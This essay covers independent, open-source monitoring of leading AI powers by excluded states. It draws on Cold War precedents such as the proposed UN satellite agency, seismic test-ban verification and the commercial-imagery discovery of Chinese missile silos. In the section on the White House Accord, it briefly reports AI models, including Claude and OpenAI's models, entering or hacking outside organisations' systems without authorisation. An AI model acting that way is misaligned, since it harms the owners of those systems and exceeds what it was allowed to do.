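# Independent monitoring of leading AI powers through open sources

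## What is independent monitoring, and why would excluded states want it?

Independent monitoring means watching a state or a company without needing its permission or any information from it. Seismologists, campaign groups and journalists have watched nuclear weapons programmes this way for decades. Researchers now use similar methods to monitor artificial intelligence (AI). They measure data centers in satellite images, follow the trade in AI chips and estimate how much computation went into a new model.

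Governments that cannot build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, have the most reason to care about independent monitoring. Suppose that a few states reserve frontier AI for themselves and promise restraint in return, such as a limit on the size of the systems they train. The other states would give up the technology at once in exchange for a promise about future conduct, and they would need a way to know whether it was being kept. The states with frontier AI could report on themselves. They could also spy on one another, but they would not have to share what they found, and two powers that caught each other cheating might well prefer to settle the matter in private. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only for a side that is confident the other side is constrained too. Wagman is writing about the two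 rivals, but a state that has already renounced the technology needs that confidence at least as much and has fewer ways to get it.

Such an arrangement would be a two-tier AI regime, in which some states may develop frontier AI and others may not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the nuclear precedent. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while all other parties renounce them and only those parties must accept inspections. In return, the five must negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but no inspectorate checks whether they do.

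No agreement of this kind exists for AI as of December 2026. The United States and China have agreed to much less. In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for AI in general.) At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the presidents wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's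 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how that would work. A third state would find little to check in these agreements, because the reports mention no ceiling on computation and no list of sites.

States nevertheless fall into tiers already, mostly without having signed anything. American export controls determine which countries may buy the most advanced AI chips, and BigGo Finance reports that Washington tightened the limits on China just before the Shenzhen meeting. China is therefore in the odd position of being both a leading AI power in the talks and a target of the controls. The talks also divide states, since only two governments take part. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen,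 2026) describes the governments of the Global South as watching from the sidelines. Some leaders have objected to the race itself. After speeches at the United Nations in September, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, welcomed their calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building" but wanted practical solutions to follow (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

### The basic terms

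A *leading AI power* is a state whose companies or agencies can build the most capable AI systems, currently mainly the United States and China. An *excluded state* is not a party to an AI agreement, or has no right under it to develop frontier AI, but is affected by what the members do.

*Open-source intelligence* consists of findings drawn from material that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as commercial satellite images, building permits, company filings, trade records and news. It is unrelated to open-source software. Most independent monitoring relies on it, though some uses private instruments, such as a scientist's own seismometer. In 2021, American researchers found fields of missile silos under construction in western China by searching commercial satellite images. How much an image shows depends on its *resolution*, the width of ground that one pixel covers. A ten-metre lorry is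 about three pixels long at three-metre resolution and more than thirty at thirty-centimetre resolution.

*National technical means* are a state's own satellites and sensors, used to check whether others keep an agreement. The term comes from the American-Soviet arms control treaties of the 1970s. These systems can be far better than anything on the commercial market, but few states own them, and an excluded state that relies on a member's satellites is not monitoring independently.

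The remaining terms describe what is being monitored. A *training run* is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and it can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations in that run. *AI compute* is the processing capacity of chips specialised for AI. Analysts often measure it in *H100-equivalents*. One unit is the 8-bit arithmetic performance of a single H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. *IT power* is the electricity that a data center's computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overhead.

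Outside observers concentrate on compute because it is easier to detect than models or code. A finished model and the code that trained it fit on a few disks, but the chips need a site, electricity and cooling, all of which leave traces in the landscape and in public records. The research organisation Epoch AI uses these traces to maintain a public database of large AI data centers. The *coverage* of such a database is the share of the world's AI compute that it has located at known sites.

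### Four parts of accountability

Information of this sort is not enough to hold anyone accountable. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane (2006) divide accountability into three elements: standards that the powerful party should meet, information that lets others apply those standards, and the ability of those others to penalise failure. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, puts more weight on the exchange between the two sides. In his account, the actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement before any consequence follows. Together, the two accounts give accountability four parts: a standard, information about conduct, a duty to answer, and a consequence.

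For example, suppose the members of an AI agreement promise to keep every training run below a fixed amount of compute. That limit is the standard. A researcher in a third country measures a member's new data center and calculates that it could pass the limit in two months of continuous work. This information is rather weak, because it shows what the site could do but not how it has been used. A duty to answer would require a body, perhaps a yearly meeting open to excluded states, where the member must explain what the site is for. If the explanation failed to convince, there would have to be a consequence the member wants to avoid, such as the release of other states from their own pledges.

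Monitoring directly supplies only the second part. It may help with the others, because publicity can embarrass a government into replying, and embarrassment is itself a kind of penalty. But a government that has promised nothing, or that can ignore the question, loses little when outsiders publish a picture of its data center. The choice of standard also limits what monitors can contribute. Outsiders have some hope of checking a limit on a site's electrical capacity, but almost none of checking a promise to train only safe models.

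It also matters to whom the powerful party is accountable. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank. In their view, the Bank had long been highly accountable to its biggest donors, and more accountability of the same kind could entrench its defects. Two leading AI powers could likewise hold each other strictly to an agreement without having to explain anything to the excluded states.

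### What insiders disclose: the White House Accord

The alternative to independent monitoring is *insider disclosure*, meaning information that reaches outsiders only because a member government, a company, its hired auditor or a whistleblower supplies it. The most prominent current example is a US domestic agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, which appears as xAI in September reports and as SpaceX in December reports.

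*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the signatories accepted. Each company should monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator should independently assess the controls. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

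Deadlines followed in December. Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that the companies would hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

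An excluded state gets very little from the Accord. The companies set the standard, and each company's information goes to a committee of its own board, to which managers and auditors answer. Görgen notes that the signatories provided for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. A ministry in Nairobi or Brasília would learn only what the companies decided to publish. The signatories never offered the Accord as a guarantee to foreign governments, however, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

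Better auditors would help up to a point. Desai (2026), in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, asks who audits the auditors, though Desai runs a firm that sells assurance services of this kind. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the evaluations that Anthropic permits will amount to meaningful oversight. More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations had already proposed conditions in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, no frontier AI company may own or govern the evaluator or be a significant customer for its other services. Payment may not depend on the findings, and the evaluator must keep full editorial control and be open about its methods and access. Even an evaluator who met all of these demanding conditions would still need the company's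 permission to get access.

Independent monitors observe buildings, power lines and shipments. Their findings do not depend on the good faith of the party under observation, so an excluded state can compare them with that party's own account. This evidence is much coarser than what insiders have, and insiders can learn things that no satellite image would reveal. Mascellino writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Basu recounts the news that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

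### Why outsiders matter to legitimacy

In the same essay, Buchanan and Keohane also make an argument of principle for outside observers. They ask what gives a global institution such as the World Trade Organization the right to rule, as distinct from the power. Their answer is that democratic states must continue to consent to it, and that it must respect basic human rights, bring benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and act in line with its own procedures and goals. But insiders generally know far more than outsiders about whether an institution meets these conditions. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require the institution to release the relevant information, and people whose interests "do not coincide too closely" with its own to check that information, piece it together and make it usable. They call these people external epistemic actors, meaning outsiders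 who gather knowledge and intend to influence what the institution does.

They argue that an institution that persistently withholds what outsiders need to judge it creates a presumption that it is illegitimate, just as a buyer may fairly infer that a used car is bad if the seller will not let an independent mechanic look at it. They also argue that uncertainty gives officials a reason to behave well. Officials know more than any of their critics, but they cannot tell which facts various outside groups hold, or when somebody will combine those facts into something damaging.

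Buchanan and Keohane were writing about trade and lending bodies that need broad public support, and the argument is somewhat weaker when applied to AI. Unlike a used-car buyer, who can refuse the deal, an excluded state cannot escape the effects of frontier AI, and two leading powers might care little whether it thought their agreement legitimate. The regime would also fail the requirement of consent if its members denied frontier AI to democracies that had never agreed to the bargain, however well outsiders could monitor it.

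An obvious objection is that outside experts are unaccountable too. No electorate chose the people who interpret satellite images, and a government that relied on a handful of them would be replacing one set of unaccountable informants with another. Karlsson Schaffer (2010) raises a similar objection to Buchanan and Keohane in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, asking who may legitimately help set the terms of accountability and, more importantly, who decides who may take part. Karlsson Schaffer also accuses them of treating political disagreement as a lack of knowledge. Two governments may agree on every fact about a data center and still disagree on whether its owner has broken a promise.

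Buchanan and Keohane's own division of labour, which would leave monitoring to many separate groups and sanctions to legislatures, provides most of a reply. A monitor can publish a finding but cannot fine anyone or suspend a treaty, and a rival can show that the finding is wrong by buying an image of the same site. (Nobody outside an AI company can repeat its auditor's tests.) The reply holds for questions of fact, provided that several competent groups examine the same sites and publish their evidence. It is less convincing on what to look for and whether a given fact amounts to a breach. Excluded states would have to make those judgements themselves, through accountable governments.

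## How did outsiders try to watch the superpowers before commercial satellites?

By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union were checking their arms control agreements with their own reconnaissance satellites. Dorn (1987), in *Peacekeeping Satellites*, recounts that Soviet diplomats at the United Nations at first denounced such satellites as illegal espionage. They dropped the complaint in September 1963, when the Soviet Union apparently had satellites of its own, and the arms treaties of the 1970s prohibited each side from tampering with the other's. The two countries' missiles also threatened the rest of the world, but few other governments ever saw the pictures. France, a group of six governments and an American campaign group each tried to change that.

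### A satellite agency for all states

President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency on 25 May 1978, at the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament. The French Government (1978) followed with a detailed memorandum a few days later. The agency would be a specialised UN agency, open to any member state. It would help to monitor disarmament and security agreements and to investigate particular situations, for instance when a state had good reason to believe that a treaty partner was cheating or that another country's conduct endangered its security.

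Because satellites were expensive, France wanted the agency to grow in stages. It would begin as a centre for processing images supplied by the states that owned satellites. Next it would build ground stations to receive data directly from those states' satellites, and finally it would operate its own. Its funding would come from compulsory and voluntary contributions, and from fees paid by states that wanted it to monitor their treaties.

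On 14 December 1978 the General Assembly voted 121 to none, with 18 abstentions, to call for a study of the idea. According to Dorn, the abstainers were the Soviet bloc and one Western country, the United States. Thirty-eight governments then sent in their views, which make up document A/34/374, the UN's *Vérification des accords de désarmement et renforcement de la sécurité internationale* (1979).

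In its reply, Austria explained most clearly why a country without satellites would want such an agency. Almost no state, it said, could in practice observe the strategic nuclear weapons that endangered every state's security. Austria considered this one of the main reasons for distrust of the powers that had vast numbers of these weapons and alone could verify each other's. (Dorn's English text credits the passage to Australia, which sent no reply.) Austria also thought the agency might prevent a war. In a crisis, a power that expected the worst of its adversary could misread its own satellite data, and a second, impartial reading might restrain it. Austria therefore thought the analysts should take no political instructions. A state excluded from an AI agreement could make much the same complaint if only the members could check compliance.

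Meanwhile, a group of government experts led by Hubert Bortzmeyer of the French space agency examined whether the plan could work. Their preliminary conclusions, published in the UN's *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979), were cautiously favourable. Images with a resolution of three to five metres would reveal large weapon systems and installations. Analysts would need a resolution of about half a metre to describe most types of weapon correctly, and only a few national systems could provide that. Satellites could not check compliance with the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from the seabed, and could only partly check compliance with several others, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

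In their full report, the UN's *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981), the experts found nothing in international law, including space law, that would prohibit an international organisation from monitoring by satellite, according to Dorn. Dorn also gives their cost estimates, in 1980 prices. The processing centre would cost about $8 million to set up and $25–30 million a year to run, plus any charge for images. Ten ground stations would add $60–80 million. The satellites were by far the largest item, at around $1 billion for a system of three. A single manoeuvrable satellite for close-up pictures would cost about $1.5 billion over ten years, including development and all technical facilities. The experts noted that even the most expensive version would cost well under 1 per cent of the world's annual arms spending.

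The United States had already rejected the plan in April 1979, telling the UN that the agency was neither feasible nor desirable in the near future. Its objections would apply to any international monitoring body. Somebody would have to choose which sites to photograph, judge what the pictures showed and decide who could see them, and governments would not leave those choices to the agency's staff. Requiring consensus would soon paralyse the agency, but many governments would not accept majority votes on national security. Public quarrels over whether a state had cheated might also convince people that nobody could verify arms control.

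Access to the data was a related difficulty, because every UN member could join, including states that had not signed the treaty in question, and some of the data would be confidential. The Americans saw obvious problems in sharing all the data with every member, but they doubted that members would accept restrictions or that the agency could enforce them. They also argued that interpreting the data took long experience and information from many other sources, which the agency would lack. The agency would have to choose satellites before anyone knew what future treaties would require them to observe. The Americans thought the total cost might equal the UN's entire budget.

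The most damaging American objection was that in its early stages the agency would have no satellites and would depend on whatever images the satellite powers selected for it. Those powers would not hand over raw data that revealed how good their systems were. Spain, which supported the proposal, similarly told the UN that the agency would be fully independent only at the final stage, when it would need its own rockets and launch site as well as satellites. The agency could therefore have stopped relying on the satellite powers' disclosures only by spending a billion dollars or more.

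Stansfield Turner, CIA director at the time, later gave a blunter explanation. In a passage that Dorn quotes, he wrote that Washington had wanted "exclusive control over the data" that it could gather and France could not. By 1985 Turner thought this had been a mistake.

France had also made a concession that would have weakened even a fully equipped agency. Although a satellite can observe a country without its permission, the French memorandum often required the agency to get consent. The agency could monitor an existing treaty only if all the parties agreed, and it could investigate one state's complaint about another only if the accused state consented. The Security Council could request an investigation without that consent, but both superpowers had a veto there. Austria could therefore have joined the agency and paid its share without gaining the right to an investigation of Soviet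 or American missiles. France presumably hoped to reassure governments that worried about sovereignty, though Cuba still objected that the plan did not rule out interference in states' internal affairs.

Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, proposed that states that were neither great powers nor nuclear-armed launch satellites together and publish all the results. The plan would not have needed the consent of the countries being watched, but no group of states offered to fund it.

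The French plan lost momentum after the experts reported. It was on the provisional agenda of the General Assembly's second special session on disarmament in 1982, but the session never discussed its substance. The Netherlands, which had welcomed the idea in 1979, now warned of serious political and practical problems. In December 1982 the Assembly voted 126 to 9, with 11 abstentions, to ask for a report on practical arrangements. Neither of the superpowers, which had the satellites, voted in favor. The Soviet Union moved from abstaining to voting against, and the United States abstained again. The Secretary-General replied in 1983 that states would have to create the agency by treaty, and none of the 126 took that step.

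### Six governments offer to monitor a test moratorium

Underground nuclear tests are in one respect easier to watch from abroad than missiles, because their shock waves travel through the earth. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), seismic stations around the world readily detect an explosion of 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Much smaller explosions are harder to detect from a distance and to distinguish from earthquakes, so opponents of a complete test ban in the 1980s could argue that nobody would be able to verify it.

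Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania launched the Six-Nation Initiative in May 1984 at the suggestion of Parliamentarians for World Order, a network of more than 600 legislators in 33 countries. *'At last, our voice is heard in the world'* (Karamouzi, 2019) covers the initiative's history. The six leaders first called on the nuclear powers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In Delhi in January 1985, they proposed a twelve-month suspension of tests and offered to help verify it from their own territories.

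The leaders made a much more specific offer at Ixtapa, Mexico, on 7 August 1986. The text is in the UN's *Lettre datée du 14 août 1986, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1986). They complained that for forty years the nuclear powers had been almost solely responsible for ending the arms race, while everyone else had been spectators. They offered to place five to eight linked seismic stations around each of the three test sites in recent use: Nevada, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. Portable instruments would let them start quickly. They would run the stations for an initial year and share all the data with both superpowers. At such short range, they expected to detect explosions of a few kilotons or even a few tonnes.

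To cover the rest of the two countries, the six would send observers to 20 to 30 existing seismic stations in each country. The observers would check that the staff used the instruments properly and reported everything they recorded. Experts from the six countries would also take part in inspections on the test sites, where a shallow earthquake might look like a bomb on the instruments, and in inspections of large chemical explosions elsewhere. The six would pay for the scheme, according to Karamouzi.

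Nearly all of this required the consent of both superpowers. The exception was a more modest promise by the six to exchange data on suspected explosions quickly, announce tests and publish joint yearly statistics on them.

The American government showed little interest. Its officials had dismissed the first appeal in 1984, and France had doubted that the six had the means to check nuclear testing. Western governments also found it hypocritical that Argentina, India and Tanzania had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though India replied that the treaty disarmed the unarmed. President Reagan wrote to the six with detailed ideas about testing, and they thanked him from Ixtapa, but he refused to join a moratorium. Time magazine reported that he was not eager for a total ban even if the two sides could work out how to verify it.

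Moscow was friendlier, which was easy because the six were asking for something it had already begun. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Soviet officials appreciated the offer of verification but said they preferred a simple moratorium. On 18 August 1986, eleven days after the Ixtapa meeting, Mikhail Gorbachev extended the Soviet pause in a statement that appeared in German as *Dritte Verlängerung des einseitigen Atomtest-Moratoriums der UdSSR* (1986). This was the third extension, so the meeting is unlikely to have been the main cause.

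The six had offered to monitor a joint moratorium, but the United States did not join one, so they had nothing to monitor. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Karamouzi calls it "quite a stretch" to credit the six with the American-Soviet disarmament treaty signed later that year, though she argues that they gave small states a voice in a debate that the nuclear powers had kept to themselves. The six also made it harder to blame the lack of a test ban on having no one to verify it.

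### A campaign group at a Soviet test site

While the six governments were drafting their offer, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, was already installing instruments. One of its scientists, the physicist Thomas Cochran, had negotiated an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences under which each side would help set up three seismic stations around the other's main nuclear test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) dates the agreement to 28 May 1986, and Cochran's *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) also gives May. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* reports that American seismologists set up the first station on 9 July. The Soviet leadership formally endorsed the scientists' agreement the same day.

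The three stations in the Soviet Union, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, were within about 200 kilometres of the Semipalatinsk test site. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that the first of them was the first Western monitoring station at any Soviet nuclear test site.

Stations so close could do more than catch small explosions. They could help to settle a dispute about large ones. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion in two steps. They first calculate a magnitude,

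m = log(A/T) + C,

where A is the largest ground movement in the first seconds of the signal, T is the length of one wave cycle and C is a correction for distance. They then find the yield, q, from

m = a + b log q + bias,

where a and b come from past explosions of known size. The American values came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, whereas the rock under Kazakhstan transmits them well, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. The bias term is meant to correct for this. An American test in Alaska in 1965, in rock that also transmits waves well, illustrated the size of the problem. The bomb had a yield of 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300.

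Van der Vink and Paine report that the US Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted in 1977 that a correction was needed, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. They argue that American governments therefore spent most of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches of a 150-kiloton limit that it was probably respecting. Paine worked for NRDC and was not a neutral observer, but the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body of the US Congress, also found no technical basis for the charge.

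Nearby stations reduce such errors because they can record several types of wave, some of which fade with distance. If each method of estimation is uncertain by a factor of K, and the errors are independent, combining Z methods reduces the uncertainty to a factor of K^(1/√Z). For example, an uncertainty factor of 2 falls to about 1.6 with two methods and 1.5 with three.

In its report, NRDC predicted that the finished stations would detect explosions on the test site as small as a few tons. The prediction applied to high-frequency instruments at the bottom of boreholes about 90 metres deep. In November 1986 those instruments were still in production in the United States, and the scientists had only surface seismometers. They also had no Soviet tests to record, because of the moratorium. Still, one of the scientists, Jonathan Berger, told the Los Angeles Times that the team was very pleased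 with the amount of data (*Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union*).

In the first week of September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues therefore set off three large chemical explosions of their own in the region. According to Cochran's (1989) chapter in *New Technologies and the Arms Race*, the team wanted to demonstrate how sensitive the stations were, measure how well high-frequency waves travelled through the local rock, and learn how chemical explosions, nuclear explosions and earthquakes differ in a seismic record.

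NRDC put the cost of the first year at $2.4 million, which made the project the group's largest to date. Even so, this cost was less than a tenth of what the UN's experts had expected a centre that only processed satellite images to cost each year.

#### The price of getting close

The low cost depended on Soviet goodwill. In its decision of 9 July 1986, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA*, the Soviet leadership told the foreign ministry to inform Washington that the government supported the project and would take steps to carry it out. The leadership was campaigning for a test ban and wanted to show that one could be verified. A seismologist interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Seismology Experts* strongly suspected that Soviet motives were not purely scientific, but thought the experiments could be valuable anyway. Soviet permission could also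 change. Moscow resumed testing in February 1987, and in June NRDC and the Academy agreed to relocate all three stations.

The American government was less welcoming. When Soviet seismologists applied for visas to choose station sites near the Nevada test site, the Reagan administration made it a condition that they first watch an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred method of measuring yields. Technicians using CORRTEX lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushes it. They have to know in advance where and when the explosion will happen, so the method cannot find secret tests and could not have helped to verify a complete ban. The Soviet side answered that its seismologists were the wrong delegation for the demonstration. The seismologists came to the United States in November 1986 without permission to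 visit the sites.

The dispute did not stop the American half of the project. NRDC had already found candidate sites in Nevada and California, and it expected to run the stations even if no Soviet scientist ever saw them. In Kazakhstan, however, it could not have installed any instruments without official approval, so the project was private but still depended on the state it was monitoring. The French satellite agency would have been an organisation of governments. Its satellites could have photographed any country without that country's consent, but France wrote a consent requirement into the rules. Monitoring from a distance can be done without permission, but it usually reveals less detail. Monitoring a data center involves a similar choice. An electricity meter inside the building would reveal more than a satellite image, but installing one requires the owner's permission.

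#### The effect on Congress

NRDC had political as well as scientific aims. In July 1986 a press report, *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, noted that the Reagan administration was refusing to halt testing partly because it considered a ban impossible to verify. The presence of American seismologists beside the Soviet test site weakened that argument. On 8 August, a month after they set up their first station, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funds for all but the smallest nuclear tests for one year from January 1987. This was the first binding moratorium on testing that the House had adopted.

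In its report, NRDC says the project led to the vote because moderate members such as Les Aspin saw it as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. This is plausible, but NRDC was describing its own success, and the Soviet moratorium, by then a year old, may have influenced members just as much. House negotiators gave up the measure in talks with the Senate, days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. Congress did not impose a moratorium until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

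The administration's later conduct suggests that its main objection was not a lack of data. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey continue NRDC's work with twelve stations in the Soviet Union. Van der Vink and Paine write that Moscow seemed willing, but the White House rejected the plan even while criticising seismologists for having no hard data from Soviet territory.

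The project had a more lasting effect on seismology. It had shown that the Soviet Union would now admit foreign instruments, and IRIS, a consortium of American universities, negotiated its own agreement with the Academy. The Geological Survey joined the resulting programme in 1988. By 1993 the partners were planning about twenty stations across the former Soviet Union, three years before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provided for a worldwide International Monitoring System.

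## How did researchers find secret missile sites from commercial satellite images?

In 1979 only a few governments had images with a resolution of three to five metres, which the UN's experts considered sharp enough to reveal large weapon installations. Landsat, the American civilian satellite programme, mostly offered a resolution of about 80 metres. France failed to get the international satellite agency it had proposed, but in 1986 it launched a civilian satellite, SPOT, and sold ten-metre images to any customer. One-metre images went on sale after an American company launched the Ikonos satellite in 1999.

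Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, a private research group, recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) that most companies in 2010 still offered satellite images with little better than one-metre resolution. At that resolution, an analyst could spot an aircraft on a runway but not identify its type. Several companies now sell images at 25 centimetres or better.

Very sharp images cover little ground, however, so a buyer has to know where to look. Searching a whole region requires wide and frequent coverage, which came later. By about 2017, the American company Planet's small satellites could photograph nearly all the world's land every day at roughly three metres. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites supplied free ten-metre images every five days. Researchers could search with cheap, coarse images and buy sharp ones only of places that looked interesting. In the summer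 of 2021, they found three enormous fields of missile silos in northern China this way.

### The training area at Jilantai

Korda writes that his colleague Hans Kristensen noticed a short video of a missile exercise on Chinese state television, then matched details in it to satellite images to locate a training area in the desert near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia. In September 2019 Kristensen reported that China was building silos there, which are reinforced shafts that hold missiles ready for launch. China then had only about 20 silos for its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

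Kristensen kept watching the area, but Google Earth was little help because most of its pictures there dated from 2013 and 2014. He subscribed to sharp images from the company Maxar, but using them to search large areas was too expensive, so he looked for new structures in the free Sentinel images and examined them in Maxar's. By early 2021 he had counted at least 16 silos under construction, as he reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *China’s Expanding Missile Training Area*. Work on one had started in 2016, on four more in 2018, and on the other eleven in late 2020.

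Builders had covered the earlier silos with solid sheds, but they covered the new ones with inflatable domes like those over indoor tennis courts. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* explains that the domes kept out sandstorms and the winter cold, which can crack fresh concrete. They also hid the work from satellites. But analysts had already seen parts of silo walls lying outside shelters at Jilantai, so they had a good idea of what a dome there concealed.

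China's domes also made its silos far easier to find, though harder to study. In an image with three-metre pixels, a silo lid six metres across is only two pixels wide. Each of the common rectangular domes covered about 4,125 square metres, or more than 450 pixels.

Kristensen suggested in the same report that a couple of new silo clusters might eventually appear elsewhere. Builders had already been working on a field of 120 silos for almost a year. Satellites had photographed it, but no outside researcher had noticed.

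### Three silo fields in one summer

Decker Eveleth, then an undergraduate, found that field in June 2021. He had spent weeks going through commercial satellite images, according to *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021), a Washington Post story in the Anchorage Daily News. Eveleth worked with Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, and they describe the find in *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021).

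Near Yumen, in Gansu province, Lewis and Eveleth saw more than a hundred shelters like those at Jilantai, each about three kilometres from its nearest neighbour. Some images taken before a shelter went up showed a circular pit. Trenches connected groups of ten sites to partly buried buildings. From this they inferred that the pits were silos, the trenches were for communication cables and the buildings might be launch control centres. They also thought the silos were probably for the DF-41, China's newest ICBM at the time. The missile type was an educated guess rather than something visible in the images, and the US Defense Department now says that China has put missiles of the older DF-31 family in these fields.

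Lewis and Eveleth say they could not have made the discovery with sharp images alone. One such image covered about 80 square kilometres, and the Yumen field extends over more than 1,000. They would have needed over a dozen images to see the whole field, and they did not yet know where it was. Planet's archive also let them see what the site had looked like earlier, which an inspector who arrives late cannot do. They had first told journalists that construction began after February 2021, but older images showed that some of it dated from March 2020.

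Korda found the next field by looking for the same domes. It was near Hami in Xinjiang, about 380 kilometres north-west of Yumen, and he and Kristensen announced it on 26 July. Builders had put domes over at least 14 sites and were preparing 19 others, according to The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten*. The sites followed a regular grid, so the two researchers extended it across the rest of the area and estimated that the field would have about 110 silos, which is the number it has now.

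The third field, near Ordos in Inner Mongolia, was harder to predict because its domes were round and its silos did not follow a neat grid. When the China Aerospace Studies Institute disclosed it on 12 August, images showed at least 29 silos under construction (*New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, Bugos and Masterson, 2021). About three weeks later, Kristensen and Korda put the number at about 40 and warned that it might grow (*China's nuclear missile silo expansion*, 2021). It eventually reached 90. The institute belongs to the US Air Force and was not a neutral observer of China, but anyone who doubted its finding could buy images of the same place.

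*A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields* (Faust, 2022) counted 319 silos in the three fields. The current figure is 320, with 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 near Ordos. It comes from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), an edition of the Nuclear Notebook, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' series of arsenal estimates. China is also building 30 silos for an older type of missile in the mountains further south and east.

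#### Checking the identification

By late 2021, there was much stronger evidence that the rows of domes in the desert covered missile silos and not, as some people had suggested, wind turbines. Builders had removed more than 40 of the dome shelters, and at Yumen and Jilantai the Federation of American Scientists could see what looked like silo hatches, small service buildings and roads with curves wide enough for missile transporters. At Jilantai, a crew appeared to be loading a missile. The Federation still called the silos "suspected" because the Chinese government had neither confirmed nor denied what they were, though American military officials appeared to have confirmed that they were silos.

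Researchers had also tried to see through a dome with radar. A radar satellite sends out its own pulses and records the echoes, so it can work at night and through cloud. In July 2021 Capella Space took a radar image of a dome at Yumen. It clearly showed the frame of the airlock and some kind of activity in the middle, where the silo was expected, but little else.

Researchers may not have found every field, because they were looking for dome shelters and could have missed a field built under different covers, or none. Faust tried to rely less on domes by asking where China could build silos quickly. The three known fields lie on flat, bare or scrubby ground near a railway. Faust looked for similar places where the bedrock was more than 25 metres down, deep enough for a missile of 20 to 22 metres, and picked eight candidate sites. This method could also miss fields, since it excluded much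 of south-western China for lack of railways. Kristensen and colleagues still listed only three fields in July 2026.

#### Silos without visible missiles

The images showed how China was building the silos but not how many it intended to fill with missiles, and researchers looking at the same images disagreed. Lewis strongly suspected a shell game, in which China would move a few missiles among many silos so that an attacker would have to destroy them all. The United States had planned something similar in the late 1970s, with 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles. The War Zone's *Is China Reviving America’s Cold War-Era “Shell Game” ICBM Deployment Strategy?* quoted Lewis as saying that 120 silos could easily mean 12 missiles. Eveleth was neutral. Kristensen and Korda were more doubtful and asked why China would need more than one field for such a scheme.

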